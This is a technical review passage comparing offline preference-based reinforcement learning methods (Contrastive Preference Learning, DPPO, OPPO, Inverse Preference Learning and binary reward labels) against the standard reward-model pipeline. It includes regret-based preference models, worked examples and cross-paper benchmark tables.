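In *Beyond Reward*, Kang, Shi and colleagues (2023) argue that a scalar reward is an information bottleneck. A person judges a whole trajectory, perhaps by the order in which things happen, and a number that depends only on the current state and action cannot express such a judgment. They add that a policy trained separately from the reward may exploit errors in it.

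Errors can also build up as mistakes in the reward network pass into the Q-function and then into the policy, as Hejna and Sadigh (2023) describe in *Inverse Preference Learning*. The reward network also needs its own settings, including when to stop training. In one of their tests, training it too little or too much produced worse policies, and finding the right amount usually takes extra labels.

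*Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2023) argues that predicting which of two clips a person prefers is an ordinary classification problem, because the labels record the person's choice, whereas no labels give the correct reward at each step.

### Preferences that follow regret

The usual reward model assumes that people compare summed rewards. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proposes that they compare how far each segment falls short of the best possible behaviour. This shortfall is the segment's regret:

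$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \big(V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big).$$

$V^*$ and $Q^*$ are the values under the best policy for the person's own reward. Each term is zero for the best action and positive for any other.

Suppose a robot in a maze receives a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches the goal, without discounting. A clip of three steps towards the goal and a clip of three steps away from it both have a summed reward of −3, so the usual model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. But each step away from the goal has a regret of 2, one for the step and one for undoing it. The clips' regrets are therefore 0 and 6, and a regret-based model gives the first clip a 99.8% chance of being preferred.

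The 2022 paper found that regret described a set of human preferences better than summed reward did and led to better-aligned policies. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) still gives this as a reason to avoid the two-stage approach.

This argument is a weaker objection to the pipeline than it seems. If labellers judge by regret, a reward network that assumes they judge by summed rewards can fit the maze labels with 0 for a step towards the goal and −2 for a step away. These numbers are the optimal advantages, $Q^* - V^*$, rather than the true rewards, but a policy that maximises them still heads for the goal. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) prove in *Contrastive Preference Learning* that using the optimal advantage as the reward leaves the best policy unchanged. Their proof is for maximum-entropy RL, which adds a bonus for varied actions.

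### Contrastive Preference Learning

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues use regret to remove reinforcement learning altogether. In maximum-entropy RL, the optimal advantage equals $\alpha \log \pi^*(a|s)$, where $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. Their method, Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL), therefore puts the policy's own log-probabilities where the Bradley–Terry formula had rewards:

$$P(\sigma^+ \succ \sigma^-) = \frac{e^{S(\sigma^+)}}{e^{S(\sigma^+)} + e^{S(\sigma^-)}}, \qquad S(\sigma) = \sum_t \gamma^t \alpha \log \pi(a_t|s_t).$$

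Training minimises the usual cross-entropy loss but adjusts the policy directly. If $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are 1, a clip's strength is the product of its action probabilities. Suppose two clips pass through the same two states, and the policy gives each action in the preferred clip a probability of 0.5 and each action in the rejected clip 0.25. The strengths are 0.25 and 0.0625, so the preferred clip has an 80% chance of being chosen. With one-step clips that start in the same state, CPL becomes Direct Preference Optimization, a well-known method for training language models.

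CPL has no free constant like the one that comparisons leave open in a reward, because action probabilities must add up to 1. But its loss can be the same for policies that differ in how often they choose actions outside the data. If the probabilities in the example fall to 0.25 and 0.125, the predicted chance is still 80%, so the loss doesn't change, but the total probability of actions that appear in neither clip rises from 25% to 62.5%. Out-of-distribution actions can therefore be a problem even without a Q-function that overestimates their value.

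CPL fixes this problem by multiplying the rejected clip's score by a number $\lambda$ below 1. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the predicted chance is 50% for the first policy and 33% for the second, so the loss is now lower for the policy that stays with recorded actions.

Hejna and colleagues compared CPL with a reward network plus IQL on six Meta-World tasks. The data came from policies that succeeded about half the time, and a program labelled 64-step segments by their regret. With 10,000 comparisons among 20,000 segments, CPL did better on five tasks when the policy received the robot's state, and the two methods did about equally well when it received camera images. With 2,500 segments and every possible pair labelled, CPL did better on four of the image tasks and tied on one. Training from images took 10.2 hours with CPL and 16.5 hours with the reward network and IQL.

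Both settings suit CPL because the labels follow its assumption about how people form preferences, and because every segment appears in a comparison, which leaves little new behaviour for a reward model to label. Comparing every pair of 2,500 segments also takes about 3.1 million labels.

### Learning from distances to clips

An and colleagues' method, Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization (DPPO), uses distances instead of probabilities. The distance $d(\pi,\sigma)$ between a policy and a clip is the average gap between the policy's actions and the recorded ones. Training maximises

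$$\log \frac{e^{-d(\pi,\sigma^+)}}{e^{-d(\pi,\sigma^+)} + e^{-\lambda d(\pi,\sigma^-)}},$$

which draws the policy towards the preferred clip and away from the rejected one. As in CPL, $\lambda$ is below 1, because otherwise the policy could move away from both clips at no cost.

DPPO first trains a transformer on only 100 to 500 human labels per dataset to predict which of two clips a person would prefer. The transformer then labels pairs from the whole dataset, and the policy trains on those labels. DPPO therefore doesn't learn a reward, but errors in the learned predictor can still affect the policy. Hejna and colleagues added a similar predictor to CPL when they had only 100 or 500 labels.

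An and colleagues compared DPPO with IQL and CQL trained on Preference Transformer rewards. The table shows normalised scores averaged over five seeds.

| Tasks | DPPO | Learned reward, IQL | Learned reward, CQL | True reward, IQL | True reward, CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running and hopping robots (6 datasets) | 78.8 | 67.8 | 62.2 | 82.7 | 85.1 |
| Robot hand with a pen (2) | 75.7 | 48.0 | 25.0 | 52.6 | 43.3 |
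| Kitchen arm (2) | 51.0 | 44.1 | 13.2 | 54.7 | 11.8 |

DPPO's largest lead is on the pen task, but little of that lead comes from avoiding a reward model. IQL loses only 4.6 points when the learned reward replaces the true one, and DPPO beats IQL by 23 points even when IQL uses the true reward. An and colleagues suspect that value learning works poorly with the hand's 24 action dimensions. If they are right, DPPO gains mainly by doing without a value function.

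DPPO's predictor also has a smoothness penalty, which keeps it from making very different predictions for two nearly identical clips. Adding the same penalty to the reward model raised IQL's kitchen score from 44.1 to 49.4, close to DPPO's 51.0. On the pen task, it raised IQL's score only to 51.8.

They left out AntMaze because the benchmark has a bug. Its recordings are based on a random goal in each episode, but the simulator always uses the same goal. When they corrected the simulator, IQL's score with the benchmark's own reward fell from 62.0 to 1.5 on one medium-maze dataset. Scores on AntMaze are therefore weak evidence for any method, with or without a reward model.

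### A learned target in place of a return

Offline Preference-guided Policy Optimization (OPPO), the method of Kang, Shi and colleagues, resembles Decision Transformer but has no return-to-go:

1. An encoder compresses each recorded trajectory into a vector $z$.
2. The policy receives $z$ as an extra input and learns to reproduce that trajectory's actions.
3. A separate vector $z^*$ moves closer to the vectors of preferred trajectories than to those of rejected ones. The encoder trains on this loss too.
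4. When the policy runs, it receives $z^*$.

The loss in step 3 is

$$\max\big(\lVert z^* - z^+\rVert - \lVert z^* - z^-\rVert + m,\; 0\big).$$

With a margin $m$ of 1, a preferred trajectory at distance 2.0 and a rejected one at distance 2.5 give a loss of 0.5. The loss is zero once the rejected trajectory is at least 1 farther away than the preferred one.

On nine datasets for HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, OPPO averaged 79.7 with scripted labels, compared with 75.9 for Decision Transformer with a learned reward. Giving the policy the vector of the best recorded trajectory instead of $z^*$ lowered the average to 64.7, so OPPO does more than select one good trajectory.

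OPPO's whole lead over Decision Transformer comes from Hopper, and OPPO did slightly worse on Walker2d. Decision Transformer was also at a disadvantage because Kang and colleagues ran it with the target returns from the original Decision Transformer paper, which are in units of the true reward, not the learned one.

OPPO used 50,000 labels for these results. With 500, its average on the three Hopper datasets fell from 94.4 to 83.6.

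### A reward inside the Q-function

Inverse Preference Learning (IPL) removes only the reward network. Like APPO, it works with the reward that a Q-function implies, $Q(s,a) - \gamma V(s')$. If an action has a value of 10, the next state has a value of 9 and the discount factor is 0.99, the implied reward is $10 - 0.99 \times 9 = 1.09$. IPL sums these rewards over each clip, puts the sums into the Bradley–Terry formula and trains $Q$ on the preference labels. In the main experiments, $V$ and the policy are trained with IQL's other two losses, both of which can use unlabelled data.

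IPL also penalises the squared implied reward. This penalty fixes the constant that comparisons leave undetermined, and removing the penalty cut the score on Hopper medium-replay from 73.6 to 10.4. But the penalty pulls rewards towards zero from both sides, so some may be negative, which is risky for robots whose episodes end when they fall.

Hejna and Sadigh ran the cleanest comparison of the four. They trained IPL and an ordinary reward network with the same solver, human labels and data augmentation on eight datasets, four from Hopper and Walker2d and four from a robot arm. The reward network averaged 83.7 and IPL 79.2. Most of that gap comes from Hopper medium-expert, where the reward network scored 103.0 and IPL 74.5, but IPL scored higher on only two datasets. IPL's results varied less between seeds, with an average standard deviation of 4.8 compared with 8.2. However, its implied reward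 keeps changing while the policy trains, and its performance often peaked before training ended.

A second test used only the labelled clips. The table shows average success rates on five Meta-World tasks at the best point in training.

| Scripted labels | Reward network, IQL | IPL |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 44% | 41% |
| 1,000 | 48% | 49% |
| 2,000 | 46% | 55% |
| 4,000 | 60% | 63% |

The lead at 2,000 labels comes mostly from one task, sliding a plate, where the reward network's success rate dropped to 24% before recovering at 4,000 labels.

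### The same labels in different hands

All four methods have scores on the Hopper and Walker2d labels that Kim and colleagues collected for Preference Transformer. The pipeline rows all use IQL.

| Method | Hopper medium-replay | Hopper medium-expert | Walker2d medium-replay | Walker2d medium-expert | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward network, Kim and colleagues' runs | 11.6 | 57.8 | 72.1 | 108.3 | 62.4 |
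| Reward network, Hejna and colleagues' runs | 60.2 | 88.6 | 71.6 | 99.9 | 80.1 |
| Reward network, Hejna and Sadigh's runs | 70.2 | 103.0 | 68.8 | 109.1 | 87.8 |
| Preference Transformer, An and colleagues' runs | 59.7 | 67.8 | 43.3 | 109.8 | 70.2 |
| Preference Transformer, Kim and colleagues' runs | 84.5 | 69.0 | 71.3 | 110.1 | 83.7 |
| IPL | 73.6 | 74.5 | 59.9 | 108.5 | 79.1 |
| CPL | 72.4 | 109.1 | 48.3 | 109.2 | 84.8 |
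| DPPO | 73.2 | 107.2 | 50.9 | 108.6 | 85.0 |
| OPPO | 93.1 | 107.8 | 74.9 | 106.4 | 95.6 |

The plain reward network's average score ranges from 62 to 88, depending on who ran it. IPL, CPL and DPPO all fall within that range. Only OPPO is clearly above it, but its policy is a sequence model, so the gain could come from that as easily as from omitting the reward model. Gao and colleagues' hindsight reward, which does use a reward model, averaged 90.0 on four Hopper and Walker2d datasets with IQL.

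CPL and DPPO are weakest on Walker2d medium-replay. An and colleagues trained both DPPO and their baseline on only 100 of the 500 labels for that dataset. Hejna and colleagues suspect that CPL did poorly because a single person labelled the dataset by fixed rules, which may not reflect regret.

### What a reward model makes possible

A reward model can label every transition in a dataset, including behaviour that no labeller saw. DPPO's predictor similarly labels pairs of clips, but its labels indicate only which clip is preferred, not by how much.

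A reward model also lets the solver account for rewards that come after a clip ends. Suppose that in one clip a robot picks up an object worth 1, and doing so blocks its way to a goal worth 10. In another clip, the robot sets out for the goal, which it would reach 100 steps later. A labeller who adds up the rewards shown in each clip prefers the first, and CPL then makes the actions in that clip more likely. If other recordings cover the rest of the route, a solver with an accurate reward model assigns the distant goal a value of $10 \times 0.99^{100} \approx 3.7$ and chooses the second course.

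If the labeller judges by regret, they prefer the second clip, and both methods learn policies that head for the goal. The labeller has done the planning that the value function would otherwise do. With an accurate fit, the pipeline can therefore use either kind of label, while CPL depends on labellers who judge by regret.

Stitching does not always require a value function. To follow the counter-clockwise orbit that Shin and colleagues taught, the robot only has to turn the right way at each point, so a direct method could probably learn it. The value function matters when the benefit of a good action comes after the clip has ended.

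### Labels of plus and minus one

*Binary Reward Labeling* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) assigns rewards directly from the preference labels, without training a model to generalise them. It gives every transition in a preferred clip a reward of +1 and every transition in a rejected clip −1. Any offline RL algorithm can then train on the labelled transitions.

Labeling every step in a preferred clip +1 and every step in a rejected clip −1 provably fits the preferences best if rewards must lie between −1 and 1 and no state-action pair occurs twice. Raising any reward in a preferred clip lowers the loss, and so does lowering any reward in a rejected one, so every reward ends up at its limit. The labels that fit best can still be wrong for individual steps, such as a stumble in a preferred clip, which gets +1.

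They then show that, under the same conditions, direct Q-learning that fits preferences through the implied reward, as IPL does, has the same solution as ordinary Q-learning on the ±1 labels. When pairs share transitions, each pair still pushes the network in the same direction under both methods, but with a different weight. The Bradley–Terry version gives less weight to pairs that the model already predicts confidently, while binary labels give every pair full weight.

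In this idealised case, IPL is a two-stage pipeline with a very simple first stage. This result does not extend to CPL, DPPO or OPPO, because they have no Q-function. The more useful distinction is therefore between methods that plan with a value function and methods that learn actions directly from clips.

The equivalence is only approximate in practice. Xu and colleagues compared methods on nine D4RL datasets, using noisy scripted labels on 20-step clips. Training with binary labels gave an average score of 65.2, compared with 56.2 for a reward network and 39.0 for IPL, although only IPL also had the full unlabelled dataset. Real networks generalise between similar transitions, and IPL uses a squared penalty instead of a hard limit.

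Binary labels performed better than the reward network on seven of the nine datasets. Xu and colleagues think this is because the labels preserve more information. Reward scale is another possible cause. In a related test with overlapping clips, the reward gap between preferred and rejected clips was 1.6 to 1.9 with binary labels and 0.3 to 0.4 with the reward network. A larger scale weakens CQL's penalty and sharpens IQL's weights unless the rewards are rescaled. Multiplying the network's output by five would have tested this explanation.

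### What the comparisons control for

Which approach is better should depend on how people judge clips, how well the data cover good behaviour, and how much of the data has labels. None of these experiments controls for all three.

The main tests of CPL use regret labels, while those of OPPO and of Xu and colleagues use labels based on summed rewards. An and colleagues tried both human and scripted labels. DPPO and IQL scored about the same with either, but CQL did much worse with the scripted ones. None of these studies compared CPL with the pipeline on the same clips labelled once by regret and once by summed reward.

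CPL has a larger lead on its densely labelled datasets than on its sparse ones. The dense datasets contain far more comparisons but cover fewer states and actions, so either difference could explain the larger lead.

The share of labelled data is the most studied factor. Hejna and Sadigh varied the number of labels and kept the solver fixed, but they used no unlabelled data, which is where a reward model should help most. An and colleagues kept all the unlabelled data and varied the number of labels on two Hopper datasets. DPPO outperformed the reward-model pipeline at every number of labels, but the pipeline used IQL, so the result doesn't separate the effect of dropping the reward model from that of dropping the value function.
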